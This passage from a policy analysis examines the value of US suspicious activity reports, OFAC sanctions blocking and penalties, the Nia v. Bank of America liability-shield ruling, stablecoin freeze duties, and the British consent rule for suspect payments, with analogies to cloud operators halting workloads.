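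An average also doesn't show how weak the weakest reports are. A bank that files whenever it sees at least a 0.02 percent chance of guilt will also file on customers who are almost certainly criminals, and together these reports could easily have a 4 percent response rate. To show that banks file too many reports, one would have to look at the ones they almost didn't file.

Law enforcement agencies describe the reports as much more useful. For *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies about all BSA reports, including SARs. More than 72 percent said they had used such reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018, most often to identify new subjects. But many investigators can use the reports even if few reports get a response, because every agent could rely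 on a few a year while millions of others go unread.

According to FinCEN, investigators ran more than 63.9 million searches of the database in fiscal 2025, but over 61 million of these came from agencies with BSA data built into their own systems, where a search doesn't necessarily involve a person reading anything. The tax authority's criminal investigators searched the data in 94 percent of their cases, but only 11.7 percent of the investigations they opened had started with a BSA filing. About nine-tenths of those investigations had started with a SAR.

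The FBI also tracks the share of its investigations linked to SARs or to currency transaction reports, which banks must file on cash transactions above $10,000. That share ranged from about 15 percent in its international terrorism program to 48 percent in its program on organized drug crime. Across the five programs that FinCEN lists, roughly 20,000 SARs named someone the FBI was investigating, or about 0.4 percent of the year's filings. Other agencies use SARs too, so the share across all agencies is certainly higher.

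A link doesn't mean the report helped. Banks file more than 20 million currency transaction reports a year, and anyone who runs a cash business is likely to appear in some of them, guilty or not. FinCEN doesn't say how often comparable people who were never under investigation appear in the database. In its survey of about 1,400 users, 91 percent called the data valuable, but FinCEN warns that the low response rate may make the results less useful.

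### The value of a report that nobody followed up

The best reply to the 4 percent figure is that a report can become useful years later. Suppose a bank reports a small importer in 2022 and nobody acts on it. In 2025, investigators looking into a fraud ring search for the importer's name and find an account they didn't know about, through a report the bank would have counted as a failure. Guy Ficco, who heads criminal investigations at the IRS, called bank filings "essential puzzle pieces" in Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*.

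*Carole House testifies to House Financial Services Committee*, from May 2026, makes a broader version of this case. House, a former White House and Treasury official, argued that sanctions enforcement, tax administration and the recovery of stolen money all depend on financial records being available to people with lawful authority to see them. In her view, privacy calls for limits on who can see the records but does not require eliminating them.

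Excessive filing is a serious problem in Takáts's model, where a report is useful only as an alarm, because extra reports get in the way of someone scanning new filings for unknown criminals. But it may do little harm to the reports' value as an archive, because a million reports about other people don't much hinder an investigator who already has a name. The tax investigators' figures suggest that they mostly work from a name, since they search the data in nearly every case but start few cases from it.

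The archive argument, however, could justify reporting every customer, since any record might prove useful one day. If the aim is an archive, a fixed rule such as the $10,000 cash report would build one without asking banks to label people as suspicious. The Clearing House, a banking association and payments company, has argued that the SAR database contains "massive amounts of noise" and has no feedback loop, according to the National Law Review. GAO also found in *Bank Secrecy Act* that agencies did not regularly give feedback to the institutions that file reports. Without feedback on which reports helped, banks have little basis for filing fewer.

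The reply also applies only to reporting. If a cloud operator reports a harmless workload, the record might be useful later, but if it halts the workload, the customer loses computing time and there is no new record to search.

### What happens when supervisors push harder

A more direct test is to see what banks do when pressure on them increases. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) did this in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, using data from the Bank of Italy and the Italian financial intelligence unit. The data included on-site inspections, any action the authorities took afterwards, the number of reports each bank filed before and after, and a measure of the reports' quality. They compared the change at inspected banks with the change at other banks over the same period, so that a general rise in reporting would not look like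 an effect of inspections.

Banks filed more reports after being inspected, especially when the authorities followed up with some kind of intervention. Gara and colleagues found that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is evidence against the simplest version of the crying-wolf story, in which frightened banks file on everyone and the additional reports are poor.

The Italian result is compatible with Takáts's model, which predicts that pressure improves reporting up to a point and damages it beyond that. Italian banks may have been below that point when the inspectors arrived. Besides raising the expected fine, inspectors can tell a bank that its software misses certain payments or that its staff need training. The journal version of the study, *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks' reporting of suspicious transactions* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2024), examines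 banks' "ability and effort" to identify and report such transactions. A larger fine would increase their effort but not their ability. The Italian result is therefore better evidence about inspections than about how US banks would respond to further increases in penalties.

American banks can also report too little. In October 2026 US regulators imposed penalties of about $1.2 billion on Bank of America. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency found that the bank had filed no SAR on 18 to 44 percent of potentially suspicious activity, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026). The bank had too few investigators for its open cases, and its automated systems failed to open cases on some suspicious activity. FinCEN found that the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs. When the bank finally made its monitoring more sensitive,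 it expected to need twice as many investigations and about 750 more staff, according to Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026).

A bank that reports defensively can also monitor too little. The filing threshold applies only after someone has noticed a customer. Before that, the bank must pay for software and investigators, and the shield doesn't reduce that expense. A bank can therefore save money by checking too few payments, then protect itself by reporting most of what it finds. Takáts's distinction between monitoring and reporting allows for this, so a high number of reports doesn't prove that a bank is monitoring carefully.

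Without one-sided penalties, a bank would have little financial reason to look for suspicious customers at all, a benefit that complaints about paperwork tend to leave out. The shield's separate effect is harder to observe, because it covers every US bank and has changed so little. Courts disagree about whether it protects reports made in bad faith, so one could compare filing by similar banks in places where the courts take different views. Even that comparison might show little, since few banks expect anyone to accuse them of filing a dishonest report.

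### Attempts to cut low-value reports

US regulators have accepted much of the banks' complaint. In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking agencies published answers to four frequently asked questions about SARs. FinCEN said in its announcement that institutions should not waste resources on work that doesn't give law enforcement the critical information it needs. The answers clarified existing duties and created no new ones, according to Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025).

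In one answer, the agencies confirmed that cash transactions close to $10,000, the level that triggers a currency transaction report, do not require a SAR on the basis of their amount alone. The bank needs some reason to suspect that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rule or otherwise breaking the law. Banks may be tempted to report every $9,500 deposit because criminals split large deposits to stay below the threshold. Two other answers, about customers whom the bank has already reported, confirmed that no separate review is required and gave banks more flexibility over when to file on continuing activity, as the FDIC's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) summarizes.

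The remaining answer, that banks need not document a decision not to file, affects the filing threshold. If a report takes $100 of staff time and a memo explaining why the bank didn't file takes $80, filing costs only $20 more than not filing. Without the memo, the difference is the full $100. Banks may keep writing memos because a written explanation would help them if a customer later proved to be a criminal.

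In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a larger change. A bank that had properly set up an anti-money-laundering program would face enforcement or significant supervisory action only for "significant or systemic failures" in running it, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN, banking agencies propose to overhaul Bank Secrecy Act compliance* (2026). Banks would also have to devote more of their resources to higher-risk customers. FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, presented the proposal to a House subcommittee in July. Examiners would judge a program's design separately from its operation, as National Law Review's *FinCEN Director's Congressional Testimony Signals a New Era for BSA/AML Compliance* explains.

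This comes close to Takáts's first remedy, since a bank would be less likely to be penalized for a single missed report. But with a full shield, even a large cut in the expected penalty leaves the threshold low. The proposal also does not revise the SAR requirements, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN's Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026). The comment period ended on June 9, and a final rule would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issued it. In late October, Haque still described the overhaul as a proposal in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (2026).

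Banks will probably judge the new approach by how regulators behave. The Bank of America penalty came while the proposal was pending, and in August FinCEN had fined UBS Financial Services $125 million over its anti-money-laundering program and suspicious activity reporting, according to Legal 500's *AML Compliance Failures* (2026). Both cases involved broad failures that regulators could still punish under the proposed standard, but a cautious compliance officer may remember the size of the fines better than the standard behind them.

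Congress is considering the simpler method of raising the dollar amounts that trigger reports. The Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act would raise the threshold for cash reports from $10,000 to $30,000 and certain SAR thresholds from $5,000 to $10,000. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 30 to 24 in January 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal's *House committee advances three ABA-backed bills* (2026), and no floor vote seems to have followed.

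Higher limits would reduce the number of required reports, but the size of a payment is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Takáts noted that the September 2001 attacks cost about half a million dollars to carry out, while launderers moved $7 billion of Russian money through the Bank of New York. Banks would have the same incentives as before for payments above the new limits.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the department was also considering taking account of how long a bank has known its customer, along with higher limits, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). A bank with ten years of records can estimate the chance of guilt better than one with ten days, so such a rule could remove weak reports more selectively than a dollar limit. But it would also give criminals a reason to buy or borrow old accounts.

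## The US duty to block sanctioned property

Checking customers against the government's sanctions list takes less judgment than deciding whether to file a SAR, but OFAC can penalize a bank that misses a listed person even through an honest mistake. The legal shield that comes with this duty covers what a bank does to a customer's property as well as what it tells the government. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the shield to precautions that the sanctions rules don't require.

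### From a listing to a blocked account

Under IEEPA, the President can declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and issue an order describing whose property US firms must block. OFAC decides which people and companies fit the description and adds them to its Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List, or SDN List. It doesn't warn them first, because they could then move their money.

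Banks check new customers against the sanctions list before opening an account or soon afterwards, often overnight, and recheck existing customers when the list changes. The FFIEC advises banks to adjust their screening software to their risks. A bank that handles many international transfers needs software that catches close variants of a name, while one with few transactions may be able to check by hand.

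Suppose the foreign company that wired $40,000 to the café has nearly the same name as a company on the list. The bank holds the payment while an employee compares the two companies' addresses, registration numbers and other details. If the listed company is a shipping firm in one country and the sender sells coffee machines in another, the employee will probably clear the alert and release the money. An employee who can't tell whether they are the same company may call OFAC's hotline.

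If the match is real, the bank must accept the payment and put the $40,000 in a blocked account. It can't return the wire, because the listed company would then get its money back. The bank reports the block to OFAC within 10 business days. By September 30 each year, it also files a report on all the blocked property it held on June 30. The café owner can't have the money, even though she is not on any list. The bank can tell her why, which it could not do if it had filed a SAR.

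She can apply to OFAC for a license to release the payment. A specific license permits a particular transaction, while a general license permits a whole category, such as reasonable service charges on blocked accounts, without anyone having to apply. If the bank confused two companies, the Code of Federal Regulations (*31 CFR Part 501*) provides a separate procedure for releasing property blocked through mistaken identity or a typographical error. The listed company can petition OFAC to remove its name from the list by arguing that OFAC had too little evidence or that circumstances have changed. It may also offer changes, such as removing a sanctioned owner. OFAC has no fixed deadline for deciding.

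Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, set out in guidance from 2014, banks must also block the property of any company in which listed people together own at least half, directly or indirectly, even if OFAC has never named the company. If two listed brothers each own 25 percent of an importer, the rule covers it. If one of them sells a 1 percent stake to an unlisted cousin, the rule no longer applies, even if the brothers still run the business. If a listed person owns half of a holding company that owns half of an importer, the rule covers both companies, although that person's share of the importer works out at only 25 percent. Ownership records are often private or out of date, so a bank may have to investigate a customer even when the government has supplied the names.

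Some payments are illegal even though no listed person has an interest in the money. For example, one unlisted company might pay another through a US bank for machinery going to Iran. The bank has nothing to block, so it rejects the payment and reports the rejection to OFAC, also within 10 business days. A rejection harms the customer less than a block, because the customer can still spend the money on something legal.

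### Strict liability and the size of penalties

OFAC can impose a civil penalty without showing that a firm knew about a violation or was careless. The U.S. Code requires willfulness only for criminal penalties. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. OFAC (2025) set the dollar figure in January 2025. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* explains that the figure stayed the same in 2026 because a government shutdown kept the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the inflation data needed to update it. A willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison, according to the regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile.

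These rules apply to every US person and company. IMG Academy, a school, agreed to pay $1.72 million for 89 dealings with two listed people, including agreements to enroll their children, according to Mondaq's *OFAC Enforcement Update*. US cloud operators already have the same duty toward listed customers.

The law does not generally require firms to have a sanctions compliance program, but OFAC considers the quality of any program when it sets a penalty. OFAC starts from a base amount that depends on whether the case was "egregious" and whether the firm reported itself. JD Supra's *Applying OFAC's Sanctions Enforcement* explains that the most important factors in calling a case egregious are whether the firm acted willfully or recklessly and whether it knew what was happening. The table gives the base amount for each violation under OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines*.

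| | Firm reported itself | Firm did not report itself |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | Half the transaction's value, up to $188,850 | An amount from a fixed schedule, up to $377,700 |
| Egregious case | Half the legal maximum | The legal maximum |

OFAC then raises or lowers the total based on factors such as the firm's size, cooperation, compliance program and efforts to fix the problem.

A March 2026 settlement with the online brokerage TradeStation shows how this works. The case concerned services that firms must refuse to people in sanctioned places, but OFAC calculates penalties for failures to block property the same way. TradeStation used two systems to keep out users in places such as Iran. New software for its mobile app disabled one in 2018. In June 2021 an employee turned off the other to install an update and forgot to turn it back on. Another employee let the firm's subscription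 to a daily alert service lapse, and for more than eight months nobody acted on the missing alerts. Over about a year, customers in Iran, Syria and Crimea made 481 trades worth $4,442,645, according to OFAC (2026).

The legal maximum was at least 481 times $377,700, or about $182 million. OFAC decided that the case was not egregious, and TradeStation had reported itself, so the base penalty was half the value of the trades, or $2,221,322. OFAC had warned the firm earlier in 2021 about other faults in its location checks, which counted against it. In its favor, TradeStation had fixed the problems quickly and cooperated, and the trades were a small share of its business. It settled for $1,110,661, half the base penalty.

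Without the self-report, the base penalty would have been about $4.8 million, assuming every trade was of average size (about $9,200, for which the schedule amount is $10,000). If OFAC had called the case egregious, the base would have been about $91 million even with the self-report. A firm's state of mind therefore can greatly affect how much it pays, though not whether it is liable. The property company Gracetown received a $7.1 million penalty over $103,750 in blocked property in a case that was egregious and not self-reported, according to Mondaq's *OFAC Imposes $7.1 Million Penalty on Gracetown Inc. for Sanctions Violations*.

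Even TradeStation's reduced penalty gives firms good reason to refuse doubtful customers. The brokerage earned less than $2,000 from the 481 trades, or about $4 each, and paid a penalty of about $2,300 per trade. If OFAC caught every violation and refusing a trade cost only the lost revenue, a broker would save money by refusing any trade with more than about a 0.2 percent chance of being illegal. If OFAC caught one violation in ten, the threshold would be about 2 percent. As with SARs, a shield against customers' lawsuits helps keep the threshold low.

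### What the sanctions shield covers

The shield in section 1702(a)(3) of title 50 has two sentences. The first releases a firm that complies with a sanctions rule or order from conflicting obligations, to the extent that it complies. A bank normally has to pay out a customer's balance on demand, but it doesn't breach that duty by holding money that OFAC requires it to block. If the government instead orders the bank to hand over the money, the bank no longer owes it to the customer.

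The second sentence protects people from liability in court for "anything done or omitted in good faith" in carrying out the statute, or "pursuant to and in reliance on" the statute or a rule, instruction or direction under it. This protection is broader than the SAR shield because it covers acts and omissions, so it can defeat a lawsuit over a frozen or closed account. But it expressly requires good faith, which most courts don't require for a SAR.

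OFAC has penalized firms that accidentally let a forbidden transaction through, even when they acted in good faith. TradeStation, for example, paid for failures that OFAC itself described as inadvertent. The shield therefore protects a bank only when it mistakenly stops the wrong customer. This favors caution, and does so more strongly if the shield covers steps a bank takes to stay well clear of a violation as well as those the rules require.

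### Nia v. Bank of America

In *Nia v. Bank of America, N.A.*, Judge VanDyke (2026) applied the shield to a bank that had gone further than the rules required. Mohammad Farshad Abdollah Nia, an Iranian citizen living in the United States, opened a credit card account with Bank of America in 2015. US rules forbid banks to serve the accounts of people who ordinarily live in Iran, except while they are outside Iran. The rules don't mention citizenship, but to avoid serving a forbidden account by mistake, the bank made citizens of Iran and other comprehensively sanctioned countries prove periodically that they were in the United States or a third country. Customers could reuse "permanent" documents but could submit a "temporary" one only once.

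Nia used his driver's license as proof until 2019. That April, as it was about to expire, the bank asked for new proof and mistakenly told him that Form I-797C, a document from his application for permanent residency, counted as permanent. He sent it in, but the bank treated it as temporary and gave it a November expiration date. In August the bank wrote that his temporary document would soon expire and asked for another by October, but the letter repeated the mistake. When Nia returned a missed call in September, an employee told him she saw nothing concerning about his account.

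Nia submitted the same form again. The bank wrote that it was insufficient, but he assumed the letter was an error and ignored it. The bank restricted his account on October 1 and closed it on October 21.

Nia sued in 2021 for discrimination under federal and California law, and sought to represent other customers in his position. The trial court held that the shield barred most of his claims. It let him continue with a claim that the bank had not given him the notice required by the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal fair-lending law, and with a related state claim. Nia dropped both so he could appeal.

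He argued that the shield excuses only acts that the sanctions rules compel. No rule required the bank to single out Iranian citizens or to close the account of one who lived in the United States. He relied on *Silesian American Corp. v. Clark* (1947) and *McGrath v. Cities Service Co.* (1951), which concerned a nearly identical shield in an older law. In both cases the government had ordered US companies to transfer German citizens' interests in securities to a wartime official, and the courts said that the shield protected the companies.

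A unanimous panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, ruled for the bank. The court reasoned that when Congress passed IEEPA in 1977, "pursuant" meant "in accordance with" or "by reason of," "reliance" meant dependence, and neither word suggested compulsion. The shield also covers acts based on an "instruction" or "direction," which the court thought need not be compulsory either. The older cases showed that a direct order was enough to trigger the shield, but not that a firm needed one.

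The court then looked at how closely the bank's policy followed the sanctions rules. The bank requested the documents most useful for finding out whether someone lived in Iran, and its internal guidance said the purpose was to comply with sanctions. OFAC's guidelines list nonresident aliens and foreign customers as higher risks. OFAC had also penalized banks, including TD Bank in 2021, for failing to collect or use enough information about citizenship. Nia cited advice from bank regulators that foreign customers are not automatically riskier, but the court replied that this advice concerned money laundering and other financial crime, while the bank was trying to avoid serving a forbidden account.

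Nia made three arguments that the bank had not acted in good faith. The first was the mix-up over the form, which the court treated as an honest mistake, noting that the bank had warned him months ahead that his document would expire. He also cited letters criticizing the policy from two senators and from the National Iranian American Council, but the judges held that other people's dislike of a policy is not evidence of bad faith. Finally, he pointed to seven complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Only one clearly came from an Iranian citizen, and the bank had served 67,000 Iranian citizens since 2016.

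ABA Banking Journal's *Ninth Circuit affirms IEEPA shields BofA from liability* (2026) concluded that the shield broadly protects discretionary acts, even if customers later challenge them as discriminatory. That is a fair reading, but the court did not decide whether the policy was discriminatory, because the shield made that unnecessary. The court also left open whether rules under the Bank Secrecy Act can trigger the sanctions shield. If they can, banks might use the sanctions shield to defend account closures over suspected money laundering, which the SAR shield doesn't appear to cover. The bank's policy let customers keep their accounts by proving where they lived. A bank that turned away every Iranian citizen would find it harder to show that it was relying on rules about residence.

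### Whether the law should protect over-compliance

A bank can't directly observe where its customers live. If the shield covered only required closures, it would protect the bank if the customer lived in Iran but not if the customer turned out to live in California, and the bank would learn where the customer lived only after it had acted. Since the bank is also strictly liable for keeping a forbidden account, it could be sued for wrongly closing a doubtful customer's account or penalized for wrongly keeping it open. Protecting reasonable checks avoids this, whereas Nia's reading would have left banks exposed in the cases where they most need to investigate.

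But banks need to know where a customer lives, and citizenship is only an easy substitute for that. Most customers never have to prove where they live to keep a credit card, while Iranian citizens at Bank of America had to prove it repeatedly and could lose their accounts over a paperwork mistake. Discrimination laws are partly meant to stop businesses from using nationality as a shortcut when it burdens people who have done nothing wrong. If customers can't sue, a bank has less reason to look for a better method, such as asking for documents only when someone logs in from a sanctioned country. TradeStation's broken location checks show that this method can fail, but a bank could combine it with other evidence.

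The figure of 67,000 customers shows that the bank did not simply exclude Iranian citizens, but it doesn't show how many had their accounts wrongly restricted. The seven complaints are little help in estimating that number, because many people who lose a credit card just apply for another instead of complaining. The court only had to decide whether this evidence suggested bad faith, but a legislature choosing a rule would want to know the error rate.

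The good-faith test also protects both a bank's policy choices and its clerical errors. Bank of America chose to check citizenship because it feared an OFAC penalty, and shielding that choice has a clear purpose. But nothing in the sanctions rules led it to give Nia wrong information about which document to send. Global Sanctions' *US appeals court judgment on IEEPA liability shield* (2026) describes him as ignoring the final request because of what the bank had told him earlier. A statute could protect a firm's policy choices but still require it to correct clerical errors promptly and pay for the losses they cause.

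For a cloud operator, the wording that defines which workloads must be stopped would matter as much as the liability shield. The outcome in *Nia* depended on detailed rules about who could have an account and on published guidance about risk. If a law only told operators to stop "dangerous" workloads, a court would have little to compare an operator's policy with, and almost any precaution might count as reliance on the law.

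### How often a name is wrong

Screening software usually produces far more false matches than true ones, because listed people are rare and many people share their names. In an invented example, a bank has a million customers, five of whom are on the sanctions list. Its software flags all five, along with 0.5 percent of everyone else. The bank gets about 5,005 alerts, and only one in a thousand is correct. If comparing dates of birth removes 99 percent of the false matches, about 50 false matches remain, and roughly one alert in eleven is correct. But this check can miss a listed person who gave a false date of birth, so a firm worried about penalties may prefer to leave it out.

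A firm that screens by name alone can flag the wrong person, as happened in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2021. The credit bureau TransUnion sold lenders an alert for consumers whose names might match one on OFAC's list, but its software compared only first and last names. In 2011 Sergio Ramirez, who was not on the list, tried to buy a car in California, and the dealer's credit check produced an alert. A salesman told him that his name was on a "terrorist list" and refused to sell him the car, so his wife bought it in her own name.

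He sued for himself and 8,184 other people with alerts in their files, under a law that requires credit bureaus to use reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. A jury found that TransUnion had willfully broken the law and awarded the group more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million. The Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that only 1,853 members of the group could sue over the inaccurate alerts, because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses during the period covered by the case. The majority held that the other 6,332 did not have a concrete enough injury for a federal lawsuit, because nobody else had seen their alerts.

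The ruling is little evidence of how often banks block the wrong person. TransUnion sold warnings about possible matches, and a careful lender could have checked Ramirez's date of birth before refusing him. But his case shows how a possible match can lead to a refusal when the person who receives it has no reason to take a risk. The salesman lost nothing by refusing to sell to Ramirez, since the dealership sold the car to his wife instead.

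The customers in *Ramirez* also had an advantage over Nia because they sued under a law that specifically requires accuracy. Congress could pair a shield with a similar duty. Firms would then be free to act on a possible match but would have to use the information they already had to rule out the wrong people.

### Blocking before the investigation is finished

When OFAC blocks property during an investigation, banks treat the property as they would a listed owner's, but the government has not yet concluded that the owner meets the legal test. In two cases, US charities challenged these blocks under the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches and seizures, and the Fifth Amendment's due process guarantee. Due process generally requires the government to give people notice and a chance to respond before or soon after it takes their property.

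In February 2006 OFAC blocked the assets of KindHearts, an Ohio charity, while it investigated whether the group supported terrorism. OFAC later told KindHearts that it had provisionally decided to list the charity, but it never completed the listing. In 2009 a federal trial judge in Ohio ruled in *KindHearts v. Geithner* that the block was a seizure and that OFAC had needed probable cause (a reasonable factual basis) and a warrant. The judge also ruled that OFAC had violated due process by failing to explain its reasons adequately or give the charity a meaningful chance to answer them. By then KindHearts had been without its money for three and a half years. A 2011 settlement let it give the remaining funds to other charities and dissolve.

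The Al Haramain Islamic Foundation of Oregon had less success in changing the result. OFAC blocked its assets in February 2004 and listed it seven months later over links to terrorism. In *Al Haramain v. Treasury* (2011, amended 2012), the Ninth Circuit ruled that OFAC had enough evidence for the listing. But OFAC had told the charity only one of its three reasons for investigating it, so the charity couldn't answer the others. IEEPA lets the government show a judge classified evidence without showing it to the other side. The court accepted that OFAC could rely on such evidence but held that it should have tried to reduce the unfairness, for example by giving the charity an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the material.

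The court found these due-process violations harmless because better procedures would not have changed the outcome. It also held that OFAC had violated the Fourth Amendment by blocking the assets without a warrant. The government had argued that a warrant requirement would interfere with urgent national security work, but the judges noted that few listed parties seemed to be in the United States. Courts disagree on whether a block is a seizure. In a 2002 case about the Holy Land Foundation, a federal trial court in Washington, D.C., said that it is not.

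These rulings limit what the government may do but don't make the bank responsible for the government's mistakes. A bank that blocked KindHearts' account on OFAC's instructions could rely on the sanctions shield even though a judge later found the block unconstitutional. Without that protection, banks would have to judge whether each order was valid, probably without seeing the evidence. The customer's remedy is to sue the government. KindHearts' experience suggests that this works badly without a deadline, because an organization can run out of money or supporters long before it wins.

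If the government ordered a cloud operator to halt a customer's workload during an investigation, the operator might need legal protection from the moment it obeyed, and the customer would need an early explanation and a quick review. A single sentence in IEEPA protects those who comply with a blocking order, but the charities had to go to court to get much of the explanation and review they needed.

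### Stablecoins and the ability to freeze

A stablecoin is a digital token designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. The issuer sells tokens to its direct customers and redeems them for money. Before redemption, people can pass tokens to one another without the issuer's help, so a token may reach someone the issuer has never dealt with. The issuer can still keep the power to freeze it, typically by writing the token's software to block transfers from addresses on its blocklist.

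The GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025, requires the issuers it licenses to have that power. They must have the technical ability and the procedures to block, freeze and reject transactions that break federal or state law. They may issue tokens only if they can also carry out a "lawful order" to seize, freeze or burn (permanently destroy) them, or to prevent their transfer. Under the Act, such an order must come from a court or federal agency, identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable particularity, and be open to review or appeal.

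In April 2026 the Treasury proposed detailed rules in FinCEN and OFAC's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026). Issuers would have to be able to freeze tokens even after the tokens leave their direct customers, but their duty to report suspicious activity would not extend that far, according to Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). A separate proposal in June would require issuers to identify only their direct customers. Sanneh reported in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (2026) that the agencies thought it unfeasible to check everyone who might hold a token.

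An issuer could therefore have to freeze tokens belonging to someone whose name it doesn't know. The issuer can do this when an order or sanctions listing gives the address, since it only has to find that address on the public ledger. Freezing is much harder if the issuer must work out who controls an address. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) explains that the Treasury's proposal leaves other laws and court orders to determine when issuers must freeze tokens, though the Treasury expects sanctions to be the main reason. The proposal also doesn't prescribe the technology issuers must use, according to Morgan Lewis' *GENIUS Act AML/CFT and Sanctions Framework* (2026).

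Congress could likewise require cloud operators to build and test a way of halting workloads, while a separate law specified when they had to use it. That would not settle who pays for a mistaken halt. An issuer that freezes tokens because of OFAC sanctions can rely on IEEPA's shield, but that shield would not cover a freeze ordered under an unrelated law, so the issuer would need another defense.

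The Treasury's proposal would also require issuers to maintain a sanctions compliance program, which Subject to Inquiry's *OFAC Details Sanctions Compliance Expectations for the Stablecoin Industry* (2026) describes as the first such requirement in federal law. For these issuers, a weak program could become a violation in itself, rather than only a reason to increase the penalty for another violation.

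The rules are only partly finished. On October 21, 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued final rules for the issuers it supervises, on matters such as reserves and redemption. It left sanctions and money laundering to a separate rulemaking, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule*. The Treasury's sanctions rule was still a proposal in early November, as Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026) noted, and would take effect 12 months after the final version is issued. The Act takes effect on January 18, 2027, according to Legal 500's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Stablecoin Rules* (2026). Unless the Treasury shortens its timetable, issuers will spend most of 2027 under a legal duty to be able to freeze tokens, without the detailed sanctions rules in effect.

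## Time-limited holds: the British consent rule and US hold laws

When a bank in Britain suspects that a customer's money comes from crime, it must hold the payment, report its suspicion and ask the authorities for consent to proceed. If they don't answer within seven working days, the bank can make the payment. The British rule falls between the usual US practice, where a bank lets a suspicious payment go through and reports it afterwards, and sanctions, under which property can stay frozen for years.

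### The consent rule, day by day

The Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes it an offense to move the proceeds of crime, or to help someone use them, while knowing or suspecting what they are. A bank has a defense if it first reports its suspicion to the UK Financial Intelligence Unit, part of the National Crime Agency (NCA), and gets consent. Bank staff who suspect laundering and don't report it commit a separate offense, which carries up to five years in prison.

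Section 335 of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* sets the timetable. Suppose the café from the earlier example is in Leeds, and its bank reports a £30,000 payment abroad on Monday, March 2, 2026. The seven working days start on Tuesday, March 3, and end on Wednesday, March 11. If the NCA consents on March 5, the bank can pay that day. If the NCA hasn't replied by the end of March 11, the law treats its silence as consent and the bank can pay on March 12.

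If the NCA refuses on March 11, a moratorium of 31 calendar days begins that day and ends on April 10. Investigators can use that time to get a court order freezing the money. If they don't, the bank can pay from April 11. Since 2017, a judge has been able to extend the moratorium by up to 31 days at a time if the investigators are working diligently and need longer. Extensions can add at most 186 days, which would hold the café's money until October 13.

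The bank may be unable to tell the owner why it is waiting, because it is a crime to tip off a customer in a way that is likely to harm an investigation. *Money laundering*, a journal article on a later Court of Appeal decision, explains that courts should not intervene during the notice period and the moratorium. The owner can challenge the agency instead of the bank. In a 2007 case summarized in New Law Journal's *Proceeds of Crime* (2007), the Court of Appeal held that the agency must keep a refusal under review and consent once it has no good reason to refuse.

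### How many payments the rule stops

British firms filed 866,616 suspicious activity reports in the year to March 2025, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes*. About 7 percent, or 57,666, asked for consent, according to the Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026). Decisions took 2.8 days on average, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026). If each request held up one payment, customers waited about 161,000 days in total.

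The NCA refuses very few requests. In 2021–22 it refused just over 2,000 of about 83,000, or 2.4 percent, and later granted many of those (Financial Institutions News, *NCA publishes SARs report 2020-22*, 2023). Refusals rose in 2023–24 (National Crime Agency, *SARs Annual Report 2024*). Refusals in cases with no earlier police investigation went up by 61 percent (AAT Comment, *The latest UKFIU SARs Annual Report is here*, 2025), so at least some holds lead investigators to suspects they were not already looking into.

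The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds* reports 2,048 measures taken against assets after consent requests in 2024–25. At most 3.6 percent of requests led to a measure, since one request can lead to several. The NCA may consent even when the suspicion is sound, because it can't gather enough evidence in time or because investigators want to see where the money goes.

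Those measures kept a record £382.6 million from suspects, though a freeze is often temporary and doesn't mean the state has confiscated the money. A single request accounted for more than £103 million of the total, and so for most of the apparent improvement. Without it, the figure would have been below £280 million, compared with the £272.6 million for 2022–23 and £240.1 million for 2023–24 given in the UK government's *Economic Crime Plan 2 outcomes progress report*.

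Britain has also tried to stop banks from asking for consent to move small sums. While running an account, a bank can let a payment through without consent if it is below a limit, which Britain raised from £250 to £1,000 in January 2023 and to £3,000 in July 2025. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 added two more exemptions. A firm that is ending its relationship with a customer can return a sum below the limit without consent. A bank that suspects only part of the money in an account can hold that part and let the customer use the rest.

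These changes probably help explain why requests fell by about 30 percent between 2021–22 and 2024–25. They can't be the only reason, because requests had already dropped 21 percent in 2021–22, before any of the changes took effect.

### How little suspicion is enough

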